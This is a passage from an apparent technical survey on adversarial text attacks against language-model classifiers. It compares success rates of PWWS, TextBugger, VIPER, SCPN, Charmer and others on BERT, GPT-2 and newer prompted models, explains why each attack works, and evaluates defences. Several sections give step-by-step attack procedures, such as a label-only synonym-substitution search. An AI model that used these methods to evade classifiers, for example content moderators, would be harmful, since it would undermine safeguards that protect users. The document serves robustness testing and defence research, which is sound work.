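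9. Label some of the texts that did not change the prediction as well. If the correct label changed and the classifier's answer did not, record an error that the success rate leaves out.

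## Testing larger and newer language models

Newer models resist several of the older attacks much better than BERT does, but researchers have still fooled every newer model they tested with altered text. Models that are prompted instead of fine-tuned can also be fooled.

### From BERT to RoBERTa

Longer pretraining alone made little difference. In *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) ran nine attacks, including PWWS and TextBugger, on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from a public model library for SST-2, IMDB and AG's News. Success rates depended only marginally on the encoder but varied by more than 20 points between datasets. They published the altered texts as STAKEOUT, a benchmark for programs that try to detect attacks.

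Since RoBERTa is mainly a more thoroughly trained BERT, this comparison does not test size. It also has no inference task.

### Altering the text or the instruction

A prompted model receives an instruction, such as "classify this review as positive or negative", followed by the text. PWWS, TextBugger, VIPER and SCPN alter the text, while PromptBench, a library for testing prompted models, alters the instruction. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the two kinds of test separately. They are easy to confuse because both use attacks such as TextFooler on datasets such as SST-2.

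Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, took six PromptBench instructions for each task and searched for the edits that lowered accuracy most. One edit changed "Evaluate the sentiment" to "Evaluane the sentiment". Accuracy fell by 13% of its original value on SST-2 and by 14% on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, lost 19% on average, while the much smaller Flan-T5 Large lost 6%, perhaps because its training included many standard tasks phrased as instructions.

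These losses are smaller than success rates of 60% or 80%, but the comparison is uneven because one altered instruction has to work on every review, while an attack on the text can use a different edit for each. The developer normally writes the instruction, and someone who posts a review controls only the text, so a test like this mostly measures how much a badly written prompt hurts performance.

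### When the model returns only a label

PWWS and the score version of TextBugger need a probability for each label. Some services return the probability of each possible next word, and a tester can turn these into label scores by dividing each label's probability by the sum of the probabilities for all the labels. If the labels are "positive" with 0.60 and "negative" with 0.20, the score for "positive" is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

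Without such figures, the tester could ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this is rarely practical. The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* answers is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 11 percentage points for 20 answers when *p* is one half. Many synonyms change the score by less than that, and 20 answers per query would raise the number of calls PWWS makes for an SST-2 sentence from about 72 to about 1,440.

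VIPER and SCPN work without scores. For word substitutions, the tester can use an attack designed for labels alone, such as the one that Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LBA*:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with synonyms of the same part of speech until the label changes.
2. Put original words back wherever the label stays wrong without the replacement.
3. Propose a different synonym at one of the positions still changed. Score the new text by multiplying two estimates, one of how often changes at that position have accompanied a wrong label so far and one of the text's similarity and fluency.
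4. Query the model if the score compares well with that of the current text, allowing for some chance. Keep the best text that still fools the model, and repeat until the queries run out.

The first step determines the success rate, and the others improve the text. Guo and colleagues allowed 50 queries for each film-review sentence in MR and 200 for each Yelp review:

| Victim | Success, MR | Words changed, MR | Success, Yelp | Words changed, Yelp |
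|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 91% | 14% | 97% | 8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, prompted | about 90% | 15% | 63% | 13% |
| Vicuna 7B, prompted | over 90% | 11% | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 72% | 20% | 51% | 22% |

On single sentences, the two prompted models with seven billion parameters were about as easy to fool as BERT. GPT-4o mini was the hardest to fool, and the attack had to change more words to do it. (The paper names a text-to-speech version of that model, probably by mistake.) In the test by Liang and colleagues described earlier, Qwen2.5 was easier to fool when prompted than after fine-tuning.

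Many of these successes are invalid. When ten volunteers labelled texts that had fooled BERT, they gave the original label to 70% of the MR sentences and 91% of the IMDB reviews. If 70% of the sentences that fooled GPT-4o mini also kept their label, the valid success rate would be about 50%. The actual rate is probably lower, because those sentences had more changed words.

Guo and colleagues also ran TextBugger on BERT with access to the model's scores. On MR it succeeded 33% of the time with 50 queries, 59% with 100 and 63% with 150. At every limit it did worse than random replacement, which had access only to labels. TextBugger uses about 20 queries to rank the words of a typical MR sentence before it edits any, and its edits normally have to pass a similarity check. Random replacement skips both steps, but its texts were less similar to the originals.

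### Answers that vary by chance

A language model may give different answers to the same request, which can look like a successful attack. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Jev, a commercial model that chooses between given answers instead of writing text. On questions it normally got right, 0.17% of its answers to unaltered requests were wrong.

A 0.17% chance of error is negligible for one try, but it adds up over 120. If such errors were independent, 120 VIPER versions of a text would have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.9983^120) of including at least one. Real errors probably cluster on a few borderline texts, so the average chance per text would be lower. Hu and colleagues sent each final text three times and counted a success only if at least two answers were wrong. They did the same with the unaltered text to confirm that the model could answer it.

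A prompted model may also reply with something other than a label, such as a refusal or a request for clarification. The tester should count such replies separately, because they are a different kind of error from calling a bad review positive.

### Ready-made adversarial texts

The test that takes the least work uses texts that someone else has already altered. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing language models, uses 576 items from AdvGLUE, the human-filtered benchmark described earlier. For SST-2, it prompts the model to answer with exactly "positive" or "negative" and scores the share of correct answers. The items include texts from TextBugger and SCPN but none from PWWS or VIPER.

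AdvGLUE++, a later set, contains texts produced by running five word-level attacks, including TextBugger, against three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. It has no SCPN texts. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which studies compressed language models, uses the SST-2 and MNLI parts of AdvGLUE++ and reports the fall from clean accuracy. This is more informative than accuracy on the altered texts alone, since a weak model can score badly on them even when the attacks have no effect.

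Both sets test a new model on texts that fooled older models, not on attacks aimed at the new one. Some of those texts may also have been in its training data, because AdvGLUE has been public since 2021. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model would resist a new attack.

The overall score also mixes tasks and attacks, so someone interested in sentiment or inference needs the score for that task. The 576 items cover five tasks, or about 115 each, which gives the score for a single task a margin of error of about nine points.

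### Eight attacks on a newer model

*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent results for SST-2. It reports attacks on Jev, whose developers call it a decision model. Jev receives the instruction, the text and the possible answers with each request and returns probabilities, so it can handle many tasks without separate fine-tuning.

The test used 50 SST-2 sentences in two formats. In the choice format, Jev picks "positive" or "negative". In the other, it judges a separate statement for each label, and the label with the higher probability is taken as its answer. Jev answered 98 of the 100 unaltered items correctly, and the researchers then ran eight attacks on those 98. The attacks included DeepWordBug, which makes misspellings like TextBugger's, and TextFooler and SememePSO, which replace words as PWWS does, but not PWWS, TextBugger or VIPER themselves.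 No attack was designed to use look-alike characters.

To check the labels, two other language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each classified the altered text without seeing its original label. The text passed only if both models gave that label. The query counts are averages over SST-2 and three other datasets.

| Attack | What it changes | Raw success | Success after label check | Queries |
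|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | Characters | 94.9% | 59.2% | 5,756 |
| SememePSO | Words | 64.3% | 13.3% | 2,027 |
| TextFooler | Words | 30.6% | 12.2% | 329 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 22.4% | 18.4% | 115 |
| SCPN | Sentence structure | 12.2% | 1.0% | 11 |
| PromptAttack-S2 | Wording of the sentence | 8.2% | 6.1% | 16 |
| PromptAttack-S3 | Sentence structure | 4.1% | 3.1% | 14 |
| StressTest | Adds a distracting phrase | 0% | 0% | 13 |
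| Plain paraphrase, four tries | Wording of the sentence | 2.0% | 1.0% | – |

The attacks that need less computation succeeded far less often against Jev than against older models. SCPN had succeeded on 53% to 68% of SST-2 sentences with BERT, and DeepWordBug on 79% with BERT and related models. The set-ups differ, but sampling error cannot explain gaps this large.

SCPN fooled Jev on 12 items, but only one of those texts passed the label check. Four plain paraphrases by a modern language model, written without feedback from Jev, produced two raw successes, one of which passed. SCPN therefore found no more valid errors than ordinary rewording. The 11 SCPN texts that failed the check also fit the earlier point that its successes against an accurate classifier are mostly invalid.

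Like SCPN, PromptAttack-S3 changes the sentence structure, but it uses a modern language model to write the new sentence. It fooled Jev less often than SCPN did, but three of its four successes passed the validity check. With so few cases, this is only a hint that better paraphrases produce fewer successes, with a larger share of them valid.

Charmer shows that Jev is still vulnerable to an attacker with enough queries. It searches directly for damaging character insertions, deletions and substitutions. In "i had to look away - this was god awful", it changed "awful" to "aiful". Jev's probability for "negative" fell from 100% to 12%, although a reader would easily recognise the word.

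The label check may be too strict for such edits. If a misspelling also makes one of the checking models misclassify the text, the text fails the check even though people would understand it. Charmer's valid success rate could therefore be higher than 59%.

### Carrying the texts over to other models

Lan and colleagues gave the texts made for Jev to five other decision models without adjusting them. These are the shares of correctly classified SST-2 items on which at least one attack's text succeeded:

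| Model | Raw, choice | Checked, choice | Raw, statements | Checked, statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 93.9% | 73.5% | 100% | 67.3% |
| KEV | 70.2% | 34.0% | 80.9% | 36.2% |
| AutoTrust | 75.5% | 24.5% | 73.5% | 28.6% |
| OpenJEV | 64.6% | 16.7% | 65.3% | 18.4% |
| Bosun | 68.1% | 31.9% | 47.7% | 36.4% |
| Liquid D1 | 77.6% | 38.8% | 85.1% | 46.8% |

The label check removed about a fifth of the successful attacks on Jev in the choice format but about three quarters of those on OpenJEV. As with AdvGLUE, texts whose correct label has changed carry over easily to other models, whereas a misspelling that exploits a quirk of Jev may not affect another model. For instance, AutoTrust and OpenJEV both still labelled the "aiful" sentence negative.

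These figures do not show that OpenJEV is more robust than Jev, because the attacks were optimized against Jev, not OpenJEV. This mattered a lot for Charmer. On the four datasets where the researchers ran it, including SST-2, its label-checked texts fooled Jev on 93% of the items and the other models on 13% to 28%. SCPN tries only about ten paraphrases and hardly adapts to the model it attacks, so its texts were barely tailored to Jev. Its success rate across all the benchmark's tasks was 5% on Jev and 5% to 13% on the other models.

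JevAdvBench has the same pattern on different tasks, such as sorting support requests and moderating posts. After a review by language models had removed texts whose correct answer had changed, these were the success rates for its three rewording attacks:

| Edit | Jev, attacked directly | Eight other models, same texts |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 24.1% | 6.7% to 12.7% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 3.2% to 10.4% |
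| Paraphrase | 8.0% | 5.3% to 13.6% |

Successful character edits needed a median of 578 queries. When Hu and colleagues used only the first proposal for each text, the three rewording attacks together succeeded 0.8% of the time on a sample of items, compared with 13.4% for the full search in the main test. For all twelve attacks in the benchmark, most of which add or reorder material instead of rewording it, the full search raised the success rate from 13.1% to 43.2%.

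Hu and colleagues call the rates for the other models lower bounds, and testers should report transferred results as lower bounds too. If a service allows too few queries for a direct attack, the tester can make the transferred texts stronger by building them against several models. It may also help to keep searching after the label changes, because a text that barely fools one model is less likely to fool another. Hu and colleagues searched until the wrong answer led by a set margin.

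Changing the question format protects less than changing the model. Lan and colleagues took attack texts made for Jev in one format and reused them in the other. On SST-2, the success rate per text fell only from 27.0% to 23.5% in one direction and from 22.2% to 19.1% in the other.

### Does size help?

Lan and colleagues also selected 141 altered texts that tended to fool several models, had people review them, and tested 30 models on them. Four of the model families include more than one size. The results cover all the benchmark's tasks, not just sentiment.

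| Family | Parameters | Accuracy, original texts | Accuracy, altered texts | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StandardOne | 3 billion | 77.3% | 58.9% | 24% |
| StandardOne | 8 billion | 84.4% | 61.7% | 27% |
| OneJev | 4 billion | 76.6% | 57.4% | 25% |
| OneJev | 9 billion | 85.8% | 56.0% | 35% |
| OneJev | 27 billion | 87.2% | 62.4% | 28% |
| Imajev | 4 billion | 74.8% | 55.4% | 26% |
| Imajev | 9 billion | 73.4% | 60.4% | 18% |
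| KEV | 9 billion | 86.5% | 51.1% | 41% |
| KEV | 27 billion | 92.9% | 69.5% | 25% |

In most families, larger models were more accurate on both kinds of text, but they did not consistently lose a smaller share of their accuracy. Size appears to help most clearly in KEV, but that comparison is unfair because the researchers had used the smaller KEV to select the texts. With 141 texts, the margin of error for each accuracy is about eight points, so most differences within a family could be due to chance.

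OpenAI's decision service, which ran a GPT-6 model, had the highest accuracy on altered texts, at 77.9%, down from 91.4% on the originals. GLiNER2.5, a small model with 340 million parameters, lost less accuracy, falling from 49.6% to 46.8%, but it had already answered about half of the original questions wrongly.

### Less evidence on inference

Of the direct attacks on large models in these tests, only those that produced AdvGLUE++ used MNLI, and none used SNLI. Even *RL-ATTACK*, from November 2026, attacked BERT in its natural language inference tests. It reduced accuracy to about 2% on both MNLI and SNLI, with fewer than 20 queries per text. In one example, replacing the full stop after "people" at the end of the hypothesis with a "g" changed BERT's prediction from entailment, with 92% confidence, to neutral, with 58%.

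The low query count leaves out the queries used to train the attack. During training, a small network uses the victim's probabilities on the training set to learn which replacements do the most damage. These queries cost little when the victim is a copy of BERT on the tester's own computer, but with a commercial model they could cost far more than the attacks themselves. A report on an attack of this kind should therefore give the number of training queries too.

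## Why the four attacks expose different weaknesses

Success rates measure how often an attack works, but not why. Researchers have proposed a different reason why each kind of edit fools classifiers. PWWS tends to insert words that were rare in the training data, and TextBugger breaks familiar words into odd pieces. VIPER uses characters whose codes are unrelated to their shapes, and SCPN changes the word order and sometimes loses words. If these were four separate weaknesses, repairing one should do little for the others. Yang and Liu tested this, and their results suggest that the attacks share some causes but not all.

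### Rare synonyms and unfamiliar word pairs

A classifier learns less about words that are rare in its training data. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, which lists many rare words, and keeps whichever one most lowers the probability of the correct label. It can therefore exploit this weakness without looking for rare words.

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues counted how often the original words and their substitutes occurred in the training data. When they ran PWWS against RoBERTa on SST-2, the natural logarithm of the count averaged 4.8 for the original words and 2.9 for the substitutes, so a typical substitute was about seven times rarer (e^1.9 ≈ 6.7). Some substitutes never occurred in the training data. Without those, the average for the substitutes was 4.0, which means a typical substitute was about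 half as common as a typical original word.

In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to an "impertinent odoriferous" one. RoBERTa's prediction went from positive with 99.9% confidence to negative with 56.3% confidence. Mozes and colleagues then tried a repair that replaces each rare word with its most common synonym or near neighbour. Here it restored both original words and the correct label. Across the SST-2 test set, it raised accuracy on the PWWS texts from 57.4% to 78.2% and lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by 1.8 points. PWWS generated its texts before the repair was applied, so the attack could not adapt to it.

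A rare substitute seems to do most harm when it replaces a word that the classifier relies on. Rarity alone does not explain these failures, since RoBERTa still labelled 87.2% of SST-2 texts correctly after words were replaced with random synonyms that were about 27 times rarer. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that four automatic attacks and human writers all used rarer substitutes, though the drop in frequency was smallest for the humans. The drop appeared in both successful and failed attempts, so it cannot explain why some succeeded and others failed.

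The repair is ambiguous evidence too, because changing "odoriferous" back to "sweet" both removes a rare word and undoes the attack. A better test would allow only substitutes as common as the original words. When Mozes and colleagues tried this, the attacks became much weaker, but the restriction also left fewer substitutes to choose from.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, looked at short runs of words as well as single words. If φ(g) is the number of times a run *g* of *n* words occurs in the training data, the frequency score of a text with *L* words is the average over all its runs:

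Φ_n(x) = (1 / (L − n + 1)) × Σ_i φ(g_i)

One study tested six attacks, including PWWS, against a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on film reviews and news items. About 91% of the altered texts scored lower than the original for single words, and 94% scored lower for word pairs. In one example, an attack changed "impressed by this tired retread" to "stunning by this tired retread". "Stunning" was more common than "impressed" in the training data (22 occurrences against six), but "stunning by" never occurred.

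This fits PWWS's tendency to choose synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Such a synonym may be common in general but rare next to these neighbours. The 94% figure is weak evidence by itself, though. Writers choose words that go together, so almost any replacement will make the word pairs rarer.

Two other results from Lu and colleagues are more convincing. They replaced random words in IMDB reviews to raise or lower the frequency score. A CNN became less confident in the correct label when the score fell, but its confidence hardly changed when the score rose. They also trained BERT on mixtures of synonym vectors, giving more weight to synonyms that formed rare pairs. On IMDB, this raised accuracy under PWWS from 34.7% to 67.0%. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses gradients to find the most damaging mixture, reached 63.4% with the same synonym lists. Unfamiliar combinations are therefore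 probably a large part of the weakness that PWWS exploits.

### Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces

BERT's tokenizer cuts off the longest piece at the start of a word that matches an entry in its vocabulary, then repeats this with the rest. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) shows how a misspelling disrupts this process. The tokenizer splits "communicates" harmlessly into "communicate" and "s", but it splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e", none of them related to nature. Some errors do less damage; according to *Adv-BERT* (2020), "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "ness" and "s", which keeps most of the meaning.

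A bad split matters mainly when it hits an important word. In *Adv-BERT*, the researchers used gradients to find the words with the most and least influence on uncased BERT, then added typos. Accuracy on the SST development set started at 92.9%. One typo in the most influential word lowered it to 69.0%, one in a random word to 86.1%, and one in the least influential word to 91.7%. This explains why TextBugger ranks the words first. (The results for many typos look less reliable. With ten typos in random words, accuracy was 39.3%, well below guessing.)

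A misspelling could do harm by removing the familiar token, by introducing misleading pieces, or both, and there is some evidence for each. In one test in *Noisy Text Data*, the tokenizer split text only at spaces, so BERT received an "unknown" token for each misspelt word instead of misleading pieces. Accuracy still dropped significantly when 5% to 10% of the text was noisy. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that misspellings hurt BERT-based models much more than adding or removing whole words did. This suggests that the misleading pieces also do harm, since removing a word loses its token too.

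Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating the effect of splitting words in *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*. Their attack inserts punctuation marks into influential words and keeps all the letters in order. BERT's tokenizer separates punctuation from letters, so a hyphen in the middle of "terrible" cuts the word in two. On the film-review sentences in MR, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 83.8% to 17.4%. Inserting a full stop lowered accuracy about five to eight points more than inserting a letter.

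Newer models seem to handle odd splits much better. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on unchanged text split into tokens in unusual ways that they had never seen in training. Across 20 benchmarks, models trained to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance with random splits, and up to 90.8% when every character was a separate token. The same models did worse before instruction training. They treated the text as if it contained misspellings and tended to imitate the errors in their output.

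These results are compatible with those of Formento and colleagues. Random splits measure average damage, while an attack searches for the most damaging place to split. The models also differ, and a fine-tuned BERT or GPT-2 classifier may not tolerate splits as well as an instruction-tuned model does.

It is less clear how the newer models recover the word. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) looked for neurons that respond to typos. Disabling them in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, lowered its score on misspelt text from 0.69 to 0.46, while disabling random neurons lowered it only to 0.61. Disabling the typo neurons also lowered the score on clean text from 1.00 to 0.73, so they probably help the model recognise words in general.

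Some misspellings succeed without an odd split. In an example from Yang and Liu, TextBugger changed "one from the heart" to "One from te hart", and GPT-2's prediction went from positive to negative. The key word had become a different word, "hart", which means a male deer.

A tester can separate these causes by changing the split without changing the text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) describes a method that represents every possible split of a text as a path through a diagram and picks paths at random. A word of *k* letters has up to 2^(k−1) splits, so "terrible" has up to 128, depending on which pieces are in the vocabulary. If random splits of clean reviews change the label about as often as random misspellings do, the split is enough to explain the errors. If random splits rarely change the label, the changed letters matter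 more.

### What the tokenizer does with an accent

VIPER also causes odd splits, but its effect depends on whether the tokenizer removes accents, which has nothing to do with how well the model understands language. In UTF-8, the usual way to store text, "e" is the byte 65 (in hexadecimal) and "ê" is the bytes C3 and AA, so the two letters have no byte in common. GPT-2's tokenizer works from these bytes and does not remove accents, so "splêndid" cannot become the same tokens as "splendid". GPT-2 could have learned that the two letters are related only from its training text, which probably contained few English words with random accents.

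The tokenizer for the uncased version of BERT strips accents by rewriting each accented letter as a plain letter followed by a separate mark, then deleting the mark. It also makes all letters lower-case. Part of the VIPER example given earlier, "A warm and fŭnny film with two spļendîd actôrs", therefore produces the same tokens as the original text, so the classifier's answer cannot change.

Other look-alikes survive accent stripping. Unicode has no rule for splitting "ø" into "o" and a stroke, and the Cyrillic "и" does not turn into a Latin letter. VIPER's description-based space can use both. The cased version of BERT keeps accents by default. A report on a VIPER test should therefore name the character space and the exact model.

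No test described here compares the two tokenizers with the same number of VIPER tries. A tester can still check the explanation without running the classifier, by tokenizing a sample of clean texts and their altered versions, then counting how many pairs produce the same tokens.

Two earlier results support the explanation. Rusert and colleagues undid most of VIPER's damage by cleaning the text, without changing the classifier. Khan and P found that losses rose with the number of extra tokens, which also suggests that VIPER and TextBugger exploit a similar weakness.

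### Word order and missing words

SCPN often changes both the words and their order, so a wrong prediction can have two causes. The earlier paraphrase about watching a child suffer kept nearly all the original words, so the new sentence structure must have caused the error. The paraphrased review of a "moody, heartbreaking" film had a new structure and also lost both adjectives, so either change could have caused the error.

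Research on natural language inference gives some reason to doubt that classifiers rely much on sentence structure. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced HANS, a test set in which the words of the hypothesis all appear in the premise. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". BERT and three other models trained on MNLI usually answered "entailment" for such pairs. They seem to have learned that high word overlap means entailment, which is a useful rule on ordinary data.

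Shuffling the words gives similar results. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, found that 98.7% of the MNLI examples they tested had at least one shuffled version that still received the correct label. In *Out of Order* (2020), Pham, Bui and colleagues shuffled the inputs of BERT-based classifiers for several GLUE tasks, and 75% to 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same.

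A classifier can ignore word order most of the time and still be vulnerable to SCPN, which rearranges sentences, because SCPN makes ten paraphrases of each one. If 75% to 90% of correct predictions stay the same after one random shuffle, then 10% to 25% change. With ten independent shuffles, at least one would change the prediction 65% to 94% of the time. SCPN succeeded on 66% of SST-2 sentences against GPT-2. The calculation is rough, because paraphrases of one sentence are not independent and a random shuffle damages a sentence more than SCPN usually does.

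If an inference classifier relies on word overlap, reordering the hypothesis should rarely change the predicted label, because its overlap with the premise stays the same. Replacing a word reduces the overlap and could change the label from "entailment" to "neutral" or "contradiction". SCPN should then succeed less often on SNLI than on SST-2, as it did, and its successes on SNLI should come mostly from entailment pairs with replaced words. Checking where those successes come from requires results for each original label.

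SCPN also misses the kind of error that HANS was designed to find. Suppose the premise and hypothesis both say that the actor paid the doctor, and a paraphrase of the hypothesis says that the doctor paid the actor. A classifier that relies on overlap will still predict "entailment", which is now wrong, but the test records a failed attack.

To separate the effects of word order and word changes, a tester can make two more versions of each SCPN text that fooled the classifier, one with the original words in the new order and one in the original order with the same words dropped or replaced as in SCPN's version. If only the first changes the classifier's prediction, the classifier is sensitive to word order. If only the second does, the word changes are responsible, and the tester should check whether they also changed the correct label.

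### Training on one attack and testing on all four

If two attacks exploit the same weakness, training on texts from one should help against the other. Yang and Liu added texts from PWWS, VIPER or SCPN to the SST-2 training data for their GPT-2 prefix. They measured accuracy after 20, 50 and 100 passes over the data, known as epochs. The table gives the first and last of these:

| Added texts | Epochs | Clean | PWWS | TextBugger | VIPER | SCPN |
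|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92.48% | 16.64% | 8.84% | 1.92% | 31.58% |
| PWWS | 20 | 87.15% | 48.11% | 47.01% | 42.12% | 48.11% |
| PWWS | 100 | 91.21% | 56.62% | 45.14% | 23.01% | 38.55% |
| VIPER | 20 | 82.59% | 38.93% | 37.51% | 53.32% | 50.85% |
| VIPER | 100 | 93.63% | 25.54% | 21.75% | 52.22% | 36.19% |
| SCPN | 20 | 72.27% | 41.35% | 42.17% | 40.14% | 54.64% |
| SCPN | 100 | 89.13% | 28.45% | 23.39% | 39.32% | 59.91% |

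After 20 epochs, training on any one attack had raised accuracy under all four. PWWS texts contain none of the accented letters that VIPER uses, but training on them raised accuracy under VIPER from 1.92% to 42.12%. The attacks must therefore succeed partly for the same reason.

With more training, the benefits became more specific to the attack used in training. Between 20 and 100 epochs, the model trained on PWWS texts continued to gain accuracy under PWWS, but its accuracy fell back to 23.01% under VIPER and 38.55% under SCPN. In every row of the table, accuracy fell under attacks the model had not trained on. After 100 epochs, the best protection against each of PWWS, VIPER and SCPN came from training on that attack. Yang and Liu suggest that the model overfits to the attack it trains on.

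That is plausible, but the length of training may matter in itself. The model without added texts had trained for 100 epochs, so the comparison at 20 epochs changes both the training length and the training texts. In another experiment, Yang and Liu used adversarial training on word vectors, with no altered texts. Accuracy under VIPER was 17% to 22% after 20 epochs but 7% to 8% after 100. Accuracy under SCPN also fell, while accuracy under PWWS changed little. So longer training can weaken the protection against VIPER and SCPN even when the model has no particular attack to overfit to. A model trained for 20 epochs on clean text alone would show how much of the early benefit comes from stopping early.

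TextBugger damages spelling, as VIPER does, but also targets influential words, as PWWS does. Training on PWWS texts for 100 epochs left accuracy under TextBugger at 45.14%, while training on VIPER texts left it at only 21.75%. In this test, TextBugger had more in common with PWWS than with VIPER, probably because TextBugger and PWWS both search for the few words that most affect the classifier's output. TextBugger's near-word substitutions, which resemble synonyms, may also contribute.

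Small changes in protection look large in the VIPER column because the attack probably had up to 120 tries per sentence. By the formula used earlier, the chance that a single version succeeds is about 3% without added texts, 0.6% after 20 epochs with PWWS texts and 1.1% after 100. The fall from 42.12% to 23.01% may therefore reflect a small loss of protection against each version. The same effect could explain why training on SCPN texts, which have no odd characters, still gives 39.32% under VIPER after 100 epochs.

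Some of the improvement may not be real. Many SCPN texts and some PWWS texts have the wrong label, so a model trained on them learns to predict the same label even when praise has turned into criticism. The test counts this as correct because it also uses the original labels. The low clean accuracy after 20 epochs with SCPN texts, 72.27%, also suggests that wrong labels reduce accuracy.

It is also unclear whether Yang and Liu reran each attack on the retrained model or reused old texts. Reusing them would make the accuracies too high, as with TextBugger's adversarial training.

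### Repairs that do not target one attack

Four other defences do not use texts from any particular attack. The table shows accuracy before and after each repair. The first three rows are for SST-2.

| Defence | Victim | PWWS | TextBugger | VIPER | SCPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on word vectors | GPT-2, fine-tuned | 24.77% → 48.38% | 17.74% → 44.59% | 4.61% → 33.44% | 30.15% → 48.27% |
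| Extra prefix at test time | GPT-2, prefix | 16.64% → 50.36% | 8.84% → 46.68% | 1.92% → 44.65% | 31.58% → 58.54% |
| PuRE | BERT, fine-tuned | 13.78% → 36.02% | 30.37% → 47.17% | – | – |
| Rewriting the input | BERT or RoBERTa | 12.27% → 81.95% | 27.44% → 88.81% | – | – |

**Adversarial training on word vectors.** This method adds a small shift *r* to the vectors of a training text, chosen to do as much damage as possible, and trains the model to give the correct label anyway:

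min_θ E[ max_(‖r‖ ≤ ε) L(y | emb(x) + r; θ) ]

Here emb(x) is the text's word vectors, *L* is the training loss and ε is the largest shift allowed. The shifted vectors usually match no real word, so the model does not learn about synonyms, accents or grammar. Even so, when Yang and Liu fine-tuned the whole model this way, accuracy improved by 18 to 29 points under all four attacks. The shared weakness may be that small shifts in the model's internal vectors change many predictions, whatever causes the shifts.

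The improvement depends a lot on the set-up. With a prefix instead of full fine-tuning, accuracy under VIPER rose only to between 7% and 8% after 100 epochs. The fully fine-tuned GPT-2 was also trained for only three epochs instead of the usual nine, which may have helped. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method on BERT in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, raising accuracy under PWWS from 13.78% to 22.30%.

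**An extra prefix at test time.** Yang and Liu record the model's internal activations on training texts that it classifies correctly, and find the main directions in which these vary. For each batch of test texts, they then adjust an extra prefix for five or ten steps to reduce

Σ_j ‖H_j (I − Q_j)‖

where H_j holds the activations in layer *j* and Q_j projects them onto the main directions. The sum measures how far the activations lie from those of correctly classified texts. The method uses only the lowest three layers and leaves the original prefix unchanged.

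On SST-2, it raised accuracy under all four attacks by 27 to 43 points. It also raised accuracy under VIPER from 23.01% to 46.95% for the model that had trained on PWWS texts for 100 epochs. That model had therefore not lost the ability to classify VIPER's texts, since a different prefix could recover many of the correct answers.

The repair helped little on SNLI. Accuracy rose by nine points under PWWS, about four under VIPER and TextBugger, and less than one under SCPN. Adjusting the activations cannot bring back a word missing from the hypothesis or correct a label that no longer fits. This may be why the gain was smallest under SCPN, but that is only a guess.

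Yang and Liu normally chose the settings of the extra prefix on development data. They also ran a more realistic test, in which the defender did not know the attack and used settings chosen for a different one. On a mixture of VIPER and TextBugger texts, accuracy was 46.0% with these settings, 50.7% with settings tuned for each attack, and 17.8% without the extra prefix. The prefix can therefore help even when the defender does not know the attack. Again, it is unclear whether the attack searched for edits that would also defeat the extra prefix.

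**PuRE.** This defence changes the vectors that BERT produces for the tokens of a text. If X is the matrix of these vectors and v_1 is the direction in which they vary most, PuRE replaces X with

X − (X v_1) v_1ᵀ

and then combines the vectors into one for the whole text. The model learns its task with this step in place. Wang and colleagues argue that common words tend to lie along the dominant direction, which gives attackers a predictable weakness. This would fit the role of word frequency in PWWS, though it is not a direct test of it. On SICK, the small entailment dataset, accuracy rose from 25.11% to 39.58% under PWWS and from 26.42% to 38.50% under TextBugger.

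Part of the gain comes from something else. PuRE estimates the dominant direction with a randomised method, so the same text can get slightly different scores each time. This can mislead an attack that ranks edits by small changes in the score. With an exact calculation, accuracy under PWWS on SST-2 was 30.20% instead of 36.02%. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, it was 5.13% instead of 18.55%, hardly better than the 4.41% of ordinary fine-tuning. (The exact version also had lower clean accuracy on MRPC.)

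Wang and colleagues ran TextAttack's standard attacks against the defended model, so the attacks could respond to its scores, but none was designed for PuRE. An attacker who averaged the scores from several queries for each edit could remove much of the randomness. PuRE helped less with Qwen2.5, where removing one direction left accuracy under PWWS at 16.91%, the same as without the defence, and removing three raised it to 21.86%.

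Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, leave the classifier unchanged and have GPT-4o rewrite the text before classification. GPT-4o paraphrases the text, summarises it, and translates it into another language and back. The classifier labels all three versions, and the majority label is used. This gave by far the highest accuracies in the table, and accuracy on clean text rose slightly, from 91.70% to 92.06%. (The paper labels these results as RoBERTa on AG's News in the caption but as BERT on SST-2 in the text.) With three small GPT-2 models trained to imitate GPT-4o's rewriting, accuracy was 76.53% under PWWS and 80.14% under TextBugger.

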